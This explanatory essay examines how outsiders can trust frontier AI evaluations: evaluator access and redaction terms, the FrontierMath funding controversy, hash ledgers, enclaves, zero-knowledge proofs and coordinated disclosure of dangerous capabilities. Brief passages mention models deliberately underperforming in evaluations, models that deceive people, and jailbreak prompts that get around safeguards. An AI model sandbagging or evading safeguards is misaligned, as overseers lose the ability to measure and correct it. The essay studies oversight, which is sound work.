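OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors regardless of their results, and some decline. Transluce is taking no money for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This standard is demanding. AI companies have given METR, for example, access to their models and tokens to run them, which METR uses for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations.

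Few of these agreements make clear what happens after a bad report. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee, which has some authority over the company, will also receive the unredacted findings, including criticism that the public can't read. But the pilot lasts only six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI plan a larger assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will probably write its report while negotiating for more access.

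| Who reads the evidence | What they can see | What limits their report |
|---|---|---|
| METR, reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in early 2026 | Unredacted text and answers to questions | METR could publicly criticise the redactions it reviewed |
| METR, four-company report | Best internal models, their raw reasoning and facts about their use | Companies could redact their own information or withdraw silently |
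| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Final model, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
| METR at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Records and saved versions of the model from one training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Redactions, and OpenAI must confirm what staff say |
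| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models, past test runs and safety documents | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
| UK and US government institutes | Early and near-final models, and non-public safety filters | OpenAI chooses which findings to report in its own documents; the UK institute also publishes results itself |
| Security firms checking software flaws | Flaws that Anthropic sends them | Anthropic publishes the totals |

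The government institutes don't need a developer's money, but they still need its cooperation to test unreleased models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it had given outside testers early versions and final launch candidates of its o3 model. It reports their findings "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI chooses which findings outsiders see unless the tester also publishes.

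The security firms have the least freedom, since Anthropic hired them and decides what they see. But they only judge whether a flaw is real, and software maintainers later test that judgement by accepting or rejecting the reports. METR's judgements about catastrophic risk rarely get such a test.

### What a redaction statement rules out

METR states at the top of its four-company report that, except where the report notes otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". This rules out one problem, in which METR bases a conclusion on information that a company then redacts without readers learning that it existed.

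The statement does not cover evidence that the companies never showed METR, and METR itself judges what counts as important. METR acknowledges that the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, which it did not consider worth noting in the statement. Each company could also withdraw unannounced until it had approved the use of its information. The report covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left after seeing where the work was heading.

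The four companies could not veto the statement because they had no right to approve the report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to give them notice, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR's position was weaker when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check only for confidential information, and it reports that it made no changes to its conclusions or tone. But it warned readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. OpenAI deserves some credit for approving the post with that warning in it, but a company that wanted to hide its influence could have refused to approve it.

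A developer with a veto can't make an honest evaluator sign a false statement, but it can have a damaging one removed. Suppose developers remove something important from one report in five, and evaluators state that nothing important is missing only when that is true. If they include this statement in half of the reports where it is true, a report without it has a 33% chance of missing something important. If they include it in all of those reports, a report without it is almost certainly missing something important. Evaluators therefore have good reason to use a standard form that readers learn to expect. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard form published by the AI Evaluator Forum.

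A veto can also influence the wording. An evaluator that expects the developer to strike out "important evidence is missing" may settle for "some details have been removed", and readers cannot know that it wanted to write something stronger.

METR's agreement with Anthropic for its autumn work let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but gave METR the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR used that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers.

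METR's willingness to publish this makes its favourable statements more credible. If it had always reported that nothing important was missing, a forecaster could not tell whether developers had been open or METR had held back criticism.

But readers still have to take much of the November assessment on trust. Between August 12 and October 29, METR saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and talked to researchers. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, and other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

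The hidden evidence does not seem to have narrowed that range much. It probably matters more for METR's estimate that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October, because METR used some of the hidden evidence to weigh AI's role against other explanations. Forecasters therefore have more reason to be cautious about the 80% than about the doubling. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

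A developer can also revise its report after an evaluator criticises it. In METR's first review of this kind, in 2025, METR and Anthropic both revised their documents several times as METR obtained more evidence. This probably improved both documents, but readers can't easily tell what METR had objected to. In 2026 METR published separate reviews of the original and revised versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, and advised readers to use the review of the original.

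### How a secret contract compromised a benchmark

Confidentiality can also hide facts about the intermediary. In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a math benchmark whose problems it had kept unpublished so that AI models could not learn the answers in training. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025).

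Epoch AI first publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support that same day. In January 2025 a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the people who wrote the problems had not known about it. The Decoder reported that more than 60 people had written problems and had signed NDAs to keep them secret. Most had thought that only Epoch AI would use their work.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch AI would keep to itself. Epoch AI needed permission from OpenAI to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only around the time of o3's launch.

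The secrecy had therefore kept the problems from the public and OpenAI's rivals, but not from OpenAI. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised in the comments and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several commenters were not reassured, pointing out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it, by trying many versions of a model and keeping the changes that raise the score.

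None of this shows that o3's score was inflated. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought it was genuine, but said he couldn't vouch for it until Epoch AI had tested the model on the 50 problems, which it was still preparing. Even that test would have been imprecise, because a score of 25% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Such a result would rule out a true score of 2% but not one of 20%.

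The score should have moved a forecaster less if she knew that OpenAI had the problems and most of the solutions. Suppose she gave a 20% probability to a real leap in mathematical ability, and thought a score this high was 90% likely if there had been one. If she believed that no developer could see the problems, she might have thought such a score only 5% likely without a leap, and raised her probability of a leap to 82%. If she knew what OpenAI had, she might have raised the 5% to 20%, and her probability of a leap would have risen only to 53%.

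Epoch AI accepted part of the blame. Its contract had not barred it from telling all the contributors that an AI company was paying, and Besiroglu said it should have negotiated harder for the right to say more. Epoch AI now commits to disclosing sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry, and seeks full editorial independence when choosing partners.

Epoch AI still works for AI companies. In 2026 its work for OpenAI included an audit of FrontierMath's data, and it has done projects for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. But most of its funding comes from grants and donations, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. It also discloses that it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. Readers who know about these interests can take them into account, but in November 2024 they did not know about the OpenAI contract.

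### Can a guest be a watchdog?

Evaluators can enter a company only if it lets them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to check it, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to step aside from an audit.

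METR concedes that its need for good relationships affected its four-company report. That need was one reason METR let companies leave silently and objected to relatively few redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its findings, but readers should expect such a report to be less critical than the evidence would allow.

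METR's record gives some evidence against capture, because it has published criticisms that a reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published. METR wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and that Anthropic had miscounted a missing survey response as a negative one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR said Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July.

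In both reviews, though, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low. Its independence won't really be tested until it thinks a model is dangerous and the developer wants to go ahead. In its review of the February report, METR said that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating research in any key field. A forecaster who has already taken the lack of such reports into account should give METR's agreement less weight.

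Few organisations can do this work, and METR is involved in five of the nine arrangements in the table. If its methods miss something, all five could miss it. Developers are bringing in other evaluators. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, though it gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI wants several assessors to divide the work by expertise.

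Not all of the newcomers are watchdogs. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

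More intermediaries also mean more places where secrets can leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models in March, then probed its systems in May and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

The public may also assume that evaluators are doing more than they are. Gyges thinks presenting METR as a check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight. The evaluators mostly agree that people should not rely on them too heavily. METR said its work on GPT-5.6 Sol "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight", and Transluce says embedded assessments can't replace other forms of accountability. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access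 or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. The evaluators defend these pilots as voluntary first steps, and argue that those who wait for ideal terms will learn nothing in the meantime. That is reasonable, but many more people will see a headline about independent evaluators than will read the footnotes about their terms.

Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just a verdict. Outside scientists would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they could judge the reasoning for themselves. They could also tell which evaluators were competent, which would make it harder for companies to hire friendly ones. Her example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR left out its prompts and code, but Cotra thinks a careful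 reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can.

Six weeks later METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, with most of the best evidence removed. Anthropic was willing to show that evidence to METR but not to its competitors, who can read anything METR publishes, so more evaluators, or more independent ones, would not have made it public.

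## Can evidence be checked without being revealed?

Cryptography and special hardware can let outsiders check certain facts about a document, a model or a test without revealing the rest to them or to a developer's competitors.

### Sealing a document with a hash

The simplest method is a hash commitment. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called its hash. SHA-3-512, for example, always produces 128 characters, and changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string. A developer can publish the hash of a secret report today and the report itself next year. Any reader can then hash the report with the same function and check whether the result matches the published hash.

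A good commitment is hiding, meaning nobody can work out the report from the hash, and binding, meaning the developer can't produce a different report with the same hash.

A hash doesn't hide a secret that is easy to guess. Suppose a developer commits to a whole-number test score from 0 to 100 by publishing a hash of the score alone. A reader can hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer hashes the score together with a long random value, and keeps that value secret until it publishes the score.

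When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes of reports and exploits they could not yet show. The documents concerned web browsers, a phone's lock screen and cryptography libraries, among other things. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker, but did not give the reporting dates, so readers could not work out when each was due.

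According to a footnote, the hashes prove nothing about the files' contents, which "could be empty". A company with no exploits could also have published 15 hashes, so they were weak evidence in April. They mainly made a false claim riskier, because readers would later expect to see 15 matching documents.

### What Anthropic's ledger proves

In May Anthropic began a public ledger of hashes for flaws it had reported or planned to report. By November 2 the ledger had 7,349 entries. Each hash covers a file that includes the project's name, the location of the flaw, a description, steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings at the time. Anthropic does not list among the contents a random value, which would make the file harder to guess, but an outsider is unlikely to guess the exact wording of a technical report. If Anthropic doesn't know a detail when it computes the hash, it leaves that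 field blank, so the hash doesn't commit it to any claim about that detail.

| Status of the finding | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| Not yet reported to the maintainers | Hash and commitment date |
| Reported | Also its status, severity ratings and date of discovery |
| Disclosure window closed | Also the project, the type of flaw and usually the hashed file |
| Withdrawn before Anthropic revealed it | Hash and commitment date, struck through |
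| Withdrawn afterwards | Usually the full entry, with the date and any recorded reason |

The hash stops Anthropic from quietly improving its record. For instance, if an outside firm lowers a severity rating after Anthropic has sealed the file, the published entry shows both ratings, and readers can check the original against the hash.

Withdrawals are harder to interpret. Anthropic may withdraw an entry because it retracted the finding, because someone already knew about the flaw, or because an edit to the file produced a new hash. If this happens before the finding is public, outsiders see a crossed-out hash with no reason. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the ledger for VulnCheck after an update in August. Of 2,736 entries, Anthropic had withdrawn 245 and marked only 202 as fixed. Garrity therefore questioned Anthropic's claim that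 91.4% of the reviewed findings were real. The comparison only weakly supports that doubt, since fixes take a long time and some withdrawals are only edits. Anthropic could give a reason for every withdrawal without revealing the flaw, which would help outsiders interpret them.

A hash proves that a text existed, unaltered, by the time someone outside the company could see the hash. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic says this date can be earlier than when the company computed or first listed the hash. If a hash first appeared on August 26 with a June date beside it, the hash proves only that the file existed by August 26.

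The date a hash was published matters when someone else may have found the flaw first. Garrity counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If the hash for one of these appeared only after the patch, it can't show that Anthropic's model found the flaw independently. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) also noted in June that the ledger had no entry for the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had described in April. Anthropic has since added one, but the flaw was already public by then.

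Outsiders can notice a change in the ledger only if somebody kept the earlier version. On May 23, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle copied Anthropic's first published totals into a post on a public mailing list, so Anthropic can no longer change those figures unnoticed. Anthropic also publishes a hash of the data behind each dated update. In November it openly lowered three of its totals after finding that many of its reports were duplicates.

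Even a perfect ledger would not prove that the sealed reports are true, important or typical of what the model finds. The number of entries equals about 19% of the number of candidates Anthropic's models had flagged, and Anthropic chose which ones to include.

### Opening entries at random

Outsiders can learn much more from sealed entries if they choose which ones to open. Suppose they pick 60 at random, and every one turns out to be a real flaw. If 5% of the whole ledger were bad, the chance of this would be:

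*0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, or 4.6%*

If 5% or more of the entries were bad, a sample of 60 with no bad entries would turn up less than one time in 20, so they can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 5%. The total number of entries hardly matters, so 60 would be enough for a ledger of 7,000 or 700,000. When none of the opened entries is bad, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number opened, which gives 5% for 60 and 1% for 300. If one of the 60 is bad, the limit rises to about 8%.

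The inference fails if the developer picks the entries. Even if half of the 7,349 were bad, the developer could show 60 of the more than 3,600 good ones. A clean sample is then equally likely whether the ledger is excellent or terrible, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

Anthropic opens entries on a timetable, which is better than letting it choose which ones to open, but the sample is still biased. Anthropic can withdraw a mistaken finding before its disclosure window closes, and outsiders then never see the file, so the entries that do open will tend to be better than the rest.

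To prevent cheating on either side, the developer should publish the full list of hashes before anyone draws the sample. A later public lottery result could then determine which entries are sampled. Everyone also has to agree beforehand on what counts as a bad entry, such as a flaw that the maintainers reject. A file that the developer refuses to open, or has withdrawn without explanation, should also count as bad.

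Opening 60 random entries before their embargoes end would expose flaws that nobody has patched. Outsiders could instead draw the 60 now and open each one when its embargo ends. If they can't wait, a trusted intermediary could read the entries in private, and the public would at least know that the developer had not chosen which ones the intermediary saw.

A developer could also seal a list of safety tests before running any of them. Readers could later check that the developer had not dropped a test after a disappointing result, though it could still run tests that were not on the list.

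### Learning one fact and nothing else

Hashes only help once somebody opens the document. *Structured transparency* is a broader term for arrangements that let people learn an agreed fact while the rest stays secret. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without anyone looking inside.

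Sharing confidential evidence is difficult for three reasons. Once somebody has a copy of a secret, its owner can't control what they do with it. Facts also come bundled together, so a person who shows a driving licence to prove their age reveals their address as well. An intermediary who reads everything solves both problems, but then somebody has to watch the intermediary. Technical methods are meant to reduce the need for one.

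### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the owner of the machine can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The enclave uses this key to sign a hash of the software it is running, a step called attestation. Anyone who has inspected the software can compare its hash with the signed one before sending in any data.

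In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced that outsiders had used an enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, on secret prompts. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, ran one test with prompts from MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks. These prompts were meant to elicit help with weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran another test with its own prompts.

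Normally an evaluator has to send its prompts to the developer, where they may leak into later training data even if a contract forbids it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. They describe the procedure for avoiding this:

1. One side starts an enclave on a cloud computer. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
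2. Both sides check the signed hash of the enclave's software.
3. The developer uploads the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and the evaluator uploads its prompts. Both are encrypted on the way in.
4. Each side reads the other's code, and the enclave runs it only after both approve. Either side may black out lines that contain trade secrets, as long as those lines use only approved functions that can't send data out.
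5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed on, and shuts down.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could not see AVERI's prompts or the model's answers, and that AVERI could not see the model's weights. OpenMined is the nonprofit that develops PySyft, the software both sides used.

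Trask and colleagues put the computing slowdown at less than 5%, a figure from Nvidia, which makes the chip. Legal agreements and code reviews took more effort than the computing did.

The pilot's guarantee was weaker than the general design allows. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together against the user. In this pilot, Google was the cloud provider, owned the model under test, and ran the services that signed and checked the attestation. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and rewriting it would have taken too long, so AVERI could neither inspect all of it nor confine it to approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits. Google had little reason to steal a set of prompts in such a visible experiment, but a forecaster should put less trust in the same arrangement if the score matters a lot to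 the developer.

Enclaves can also have ordinary bugs. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of the enclaves that Meta uses to run AI features on private WhatsApp messages. The auditors found 28 problems, including eight high-severity ones that could have let attackers get around the privacy protections. Meta had a strong incentive to build that system well, so an enclave built hastily for a single evaluation could easily be worse.

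Model size is another limit, because the largest models need many processors at once and Trask and colleagues have not yet extended their method to a large cluster. Still, the field has moved quickly. As recently as January, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, evaluations that kept both sides' information secret had used only a small language model. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on private evaluations.

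If the two sides can keep an enclave's results private, a developer could still arrange ten tests and announce only the best. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose making this harder by having the enclave send each result to a public log, together with hashes of the model and the test. When customers later use the model inside another enclave, they can check that it has the same hash as the one the auditor tested. This would help them detect whether the developer has changed the model without changing its name.

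Schnabl and colleagues tried the design on a small version of Llama 3.1 with enclaves that could not use graphics processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor, and ran about 100 times slower. Using ordinary processors instead of graphics processors raised the cost about 22-fold, while the enclave itself only about doubled it. They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, which lowered its score on a standard knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. The enclave can prove that a developer made the compressed model from the full one, but not that the two are equally capable or safe.

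An evaluator can repeat a test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers can rely on the result from whichever manufacturer they trust. But this puts the secrets in more places, and a single compromised enclave would leak them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. It lets a developer prove that a secret model gave a particular answer to a particular question without revealing the model's weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how to do this for a whole evaluation.

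The developer first translates the model into a list of arithmetic steps and publishes a hash of its weights. It then runs the model on the test questions as usual and, for each answer, computes a proof that a model with that hash produced it. It bundles the proofs, and anyone can check them and add up the score. A customer who later suspects that the developer has swapped the model can demand a proof for a new answer. The developer fails this challenge if the hash differs.

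In the basic version, the test questions are public and only the weights are secret, although the proof reveals the general type of model. The developer can also hide the individual answers and prove just the overall score, which takes more work. It could prove a score on a secret test too, but South and colleagues note that this score would mean nothing on its own because nobody would know what the test measured.

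The main drawback has been the time needed to generate a proof. In 2024, South and colleagues took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to generate one proof for a language model with only 250,000 parameters, though checking a proof took under three seconds. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token needed its own proof, so a 100-token answer would have taken about 77 hours of computing.

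Proofs have since become much faster on good hardware. *Sable* (2026) reports a system that needs 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token for a model with 32 billion parameters. At that rate, a proof covering 1,000 tokens takes roughly 15 to 25 seconds. An earlier system, zkLLM, was 40 to 64 times slower, though part of the difference comes from a better graphics processor. Sable does not yet hide the weights, so its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, but the paper reports a similar speed for FlashProve, another new system, which does hide them and works on a much larger model. Proofs are still slow on ordinary processors. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that a proof covering only 16 tokens for GPT-2, a model from 2019, took about 100 to 525 seconds on them, depending on the model's size.

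A faster option applies random opening to the computation itself. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to every intermediate number in a model's calculation and then opens some of them. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove a full run. This method is good at catching a developer that swapped the whole model, but it could miss a small change. Each check also reveals a few of the weights, so a developer could not allow unlimited checks.

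Even a complete proof shows only that some model with the published hash can reach the score. The developer may be using a different model internally. To detect this, outsiders would need to demand proofs for answers from the model in daily use, but they rarely see an internal model's answers.

### Secure multi-party computation

In secure multi-party computation, several organisations calculate a result together without showing one another their data. Suppose three developers each try the same 1,000 attacks on their own model's safeguards, and the attacks succeed 12, 30 and 48 times. The developers are willing to publish the average but not their own results.

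Each developer splits its count into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two. Each developer then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum.

| | Sent to or kept by A | Sent to or kept by B | Sent to or kept by C | Secret count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 40 | −65 | 37 | 12 |
| Developer B | −18 | 71 | −23 | 30 |
| Developer C | 5 | 60 | −17 | 48 |
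| Announced sum | 27 | 66 | −3 | 90 |

The three sums add up to 90, so the average is 30. Developer A has seen only −18 from B and 5 from C. If the developers draw the numbers from a large enough range, A can learn nothing about either count from those two numbers alone.

The method hides each count from the other developers and the public, but the total can still reveal information. If A and B share their counts with each other, they can subtract both from the total of 90 and learn that C's was 48. The method also doesn't prevent C from entering a false number. The developers could require each count to match an earlier hash commitment or come with a zero-knowledge proof, but both add work.

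An evaluator and a developer can also use multi-party computation to run secret prompts through a secret model. They split the prompts and the weights into random parts, then exchange messages at every layer of the model. In their 2020 paper, Trask and colleagues compare this with homomorphic encryption, in which one computer works directly on encrypted data. Multi-party computation needs less computing but far more communication. *TRUCE*, a 2024 system for private benchmarking, offers both enclaves and cryptographic methods of this kind. Its developers describe the overhead as negligible for enclaves and "tractable" for cryptography. For a large model, an evaluator would therefore probably prefer an enclave unless it distrusts the hardware. Multi-party computation is better suited to simple industry totals, such as the number of serious incidents in a year.

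### Supervised data rooms

A supervised data room is a physical or online space where outside researchers can work with confidential material but take out only what its owner approves. The public cannot see the material, and sometimes the researchers cannot see the raw data either.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). The pilot worked much like a data room, except that the final step ran in an enclave. It put no real secrets at risk, because GPT-2, which anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows from a biology dataset stood in for the institute's test. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using fake versions of both in the right format. After staff at both organisations reviewed and approved the code, the enclave ran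 it on GPT-2 and the five rows and returned only the result to the researcher.

The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, and the computation took only 71 seconds of that. At this pace, a hundred evaluations would take about 47 hours of meetings, and reviewers would need longer to check code that handled real secrets.

The approval step also lets the owner veto the researcher's questions. An owner that reads every request will see what the researcher suspects, and can refuse awkward questions without publishing anything false. The researcher can cheat too, by asking for the average of a dataset and then the average without one row, and using the two to work out the missing row. Without an enclave, the researcher also has to trust that the owner ran the code on the real data, not a cleaned-up copy.

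People in a data room can work with evidence that no fixed program could judge, such as staff messages, incident reports and training records, and they can follow up on anything odd. METR's conversations with Anthropic's researchers, for example, could not have taken place inside an enclave.

### A verified run of the wrong test

At most, these methods can all show that a stated calculation ran on stated inputs, not that the evaluator chose the right test. South and colleagues write that a verified evaluation "is only as useful as the evaluation itself". Secrecy can make a bad test harder to spot, since outsiders can't see that the questions are ambiguous or too easy. For this reason, *TRUCE* includes ways to audit the quality of a hidden benchmark.

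The methods also cannot show that the model performed as well as it could. An enclave would attest a deliberately low score like any other. A developer might submit a version with weaker tools or too little time to reason. The model may also deliberately underperform, and Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that do this in evaluations.

The value of verification therefore depends on the test. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerously good at hacking, and its developer reports a low score. A weak test gives low scores to 50% of dangerous models, while a strong test gives them to only 10%. Both tests give low scores to 95% of harmless models. The forecaster also thinks that a developer whose model scored high would falsely report a low score a fifth of the time, unless an enclave or a proof made that impossible.

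| | Developer's word alone | Verified score |
|---|---|---|
| Weak test | 14% | 12% |
| Strong test | 7% | 3% |

With the weak test, verification lowers her estimate of the danger by only two percentage points. The developer's unverified report of a good result on a strong test would reassure her more than a perfect proof of a good result on a weak one.

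## Should dangerous capabilities be reported in confidence first?

A developer that finds a dangerous capability in its model has to decide whom to tell. Some researchers propose treating the capability like a software flaw, by privately telling the people who can defend against it before the public hears. This could protect people sooner, but outside forecasters would learn of the capability later, if at all.

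### From finder to defender

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) sets out a plan for reporting dangerous capabilities in confidence first in the United States, based partly on interviews with 66 experts. The plan covers capabilities that pose a serious risk to public safety or security, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Many of these capabilities can also help defenders.

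The finder of a dangerous capability could be the developer, a contracted evaluator such as METR, an independent researcher or a government institute. Finders would report to a coordinator, ideally a government office, which would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to defenders such as government agencies, AI companies, cloud providers and firms that make DNA to order. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the coordinator would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, mostly from five to ten companies.

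In one of their scenarios, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The coordinator tells CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which checks the result and alerts the National Security Council. The developer tightens its security, and agencies use the model to find and fix flaws. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect.

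With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose the defenders itself and told the public at once. Under the 2024 plan, officials would have helped choose them, and the public might have heard much later.

Defenders may need early access to the model as well as a warning. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) modelled a race in which a defender must find a flaw, write a fix, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw, either directly or by working backwards from the fix, and exploit it. They found that the defender does best with a head start, and that if both sides get a new AI model at once, the defender is no better off and may be worse off.

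This result supports limited releases such as Project Glasswing, but it assumes that attackers have only the previous generation of models in the meantime. Landolt and colleagues also took their estimates of each side's AI capabilities from a panel of language models, so the result is better evidence for giving defenders a head start than for any particular length of head start.

### Flaws in the AI system itself

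Outsiders also find flaws in AI models, such as a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies' terms of service often forbid this kind of research, so a tester who reports a flaw risks a ban or legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour, which would protect people who test AI systems in the public interest. Security researchers already have similar protections.

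A prompt that works against one company's model often works against others, so reporting it to only one developer may leave the rest exposed. If an image model readily produces sexual images of children, the suppliers of its training data should check their collections for real ones, and companies that build products on the model should check those products. Bommasani and colleagues therefore call for a system that sends each report to everyone who may need to act on it.

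O'Brien and colleagues want developers to give independent researchers a clear way to report dangerous capabilities, perhaps next to the existing page for reporting security flaws. They admit that dangerous capabilities and security flaws can be hard to separate, since a tester may have to break a safeguard to discover what the model can do.

### Why a capability is harder to embargo

A software maker can usually end an embargo by releasing a fix, but many AI capabilities have no fix. In another of the 2024 scenarios, academics discover that an AI tool can design dangerous viruses. Firms that make DNA to order generally screen for sequences that resemble known threats, but the tool's designs can look different and do the same harm. Defenders would have to invent new screening methods and restrict access to the tool, and many other people could build a similar one within 6 to 12 months. Secrecy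 helps only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it.

There may also be no one clearly responsible for handling a dangerous capability. The maker of a flawed program is responsible for its code, and US agencies already deal with biological and cyber threats. But O'Brien and colleagues found no agency clearly responsible for models that deceive people or act on their own. They suggest that the coordinator track these risks until a more suitable organization takes responsibility for them.

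It can be hard to say when a capability has been found, because it may grow a little with each model. Several of the experts worried that a system built to catch sudden jumps would miss a danger that grew gradually. Shared severity levels would help, but people would have to agree on what the levels mean. One official might call a capability "high" risk if it could be expected to cause 10 deaths, and another only if it could be expected to cause 1,000.

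O'Brien and colleagues want time limits for telling the government, and cite a US law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a cyber incident. But their plan has no deadline for telling the public, like the 90-day deadline for publishing software flaws. For forecasters, this is the most important difference, because the embargo may never end if defenders are never fully ready. Forecasters could then never check whether a warning was right, or even learn that it had been given.

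### When a warning spurs a rival

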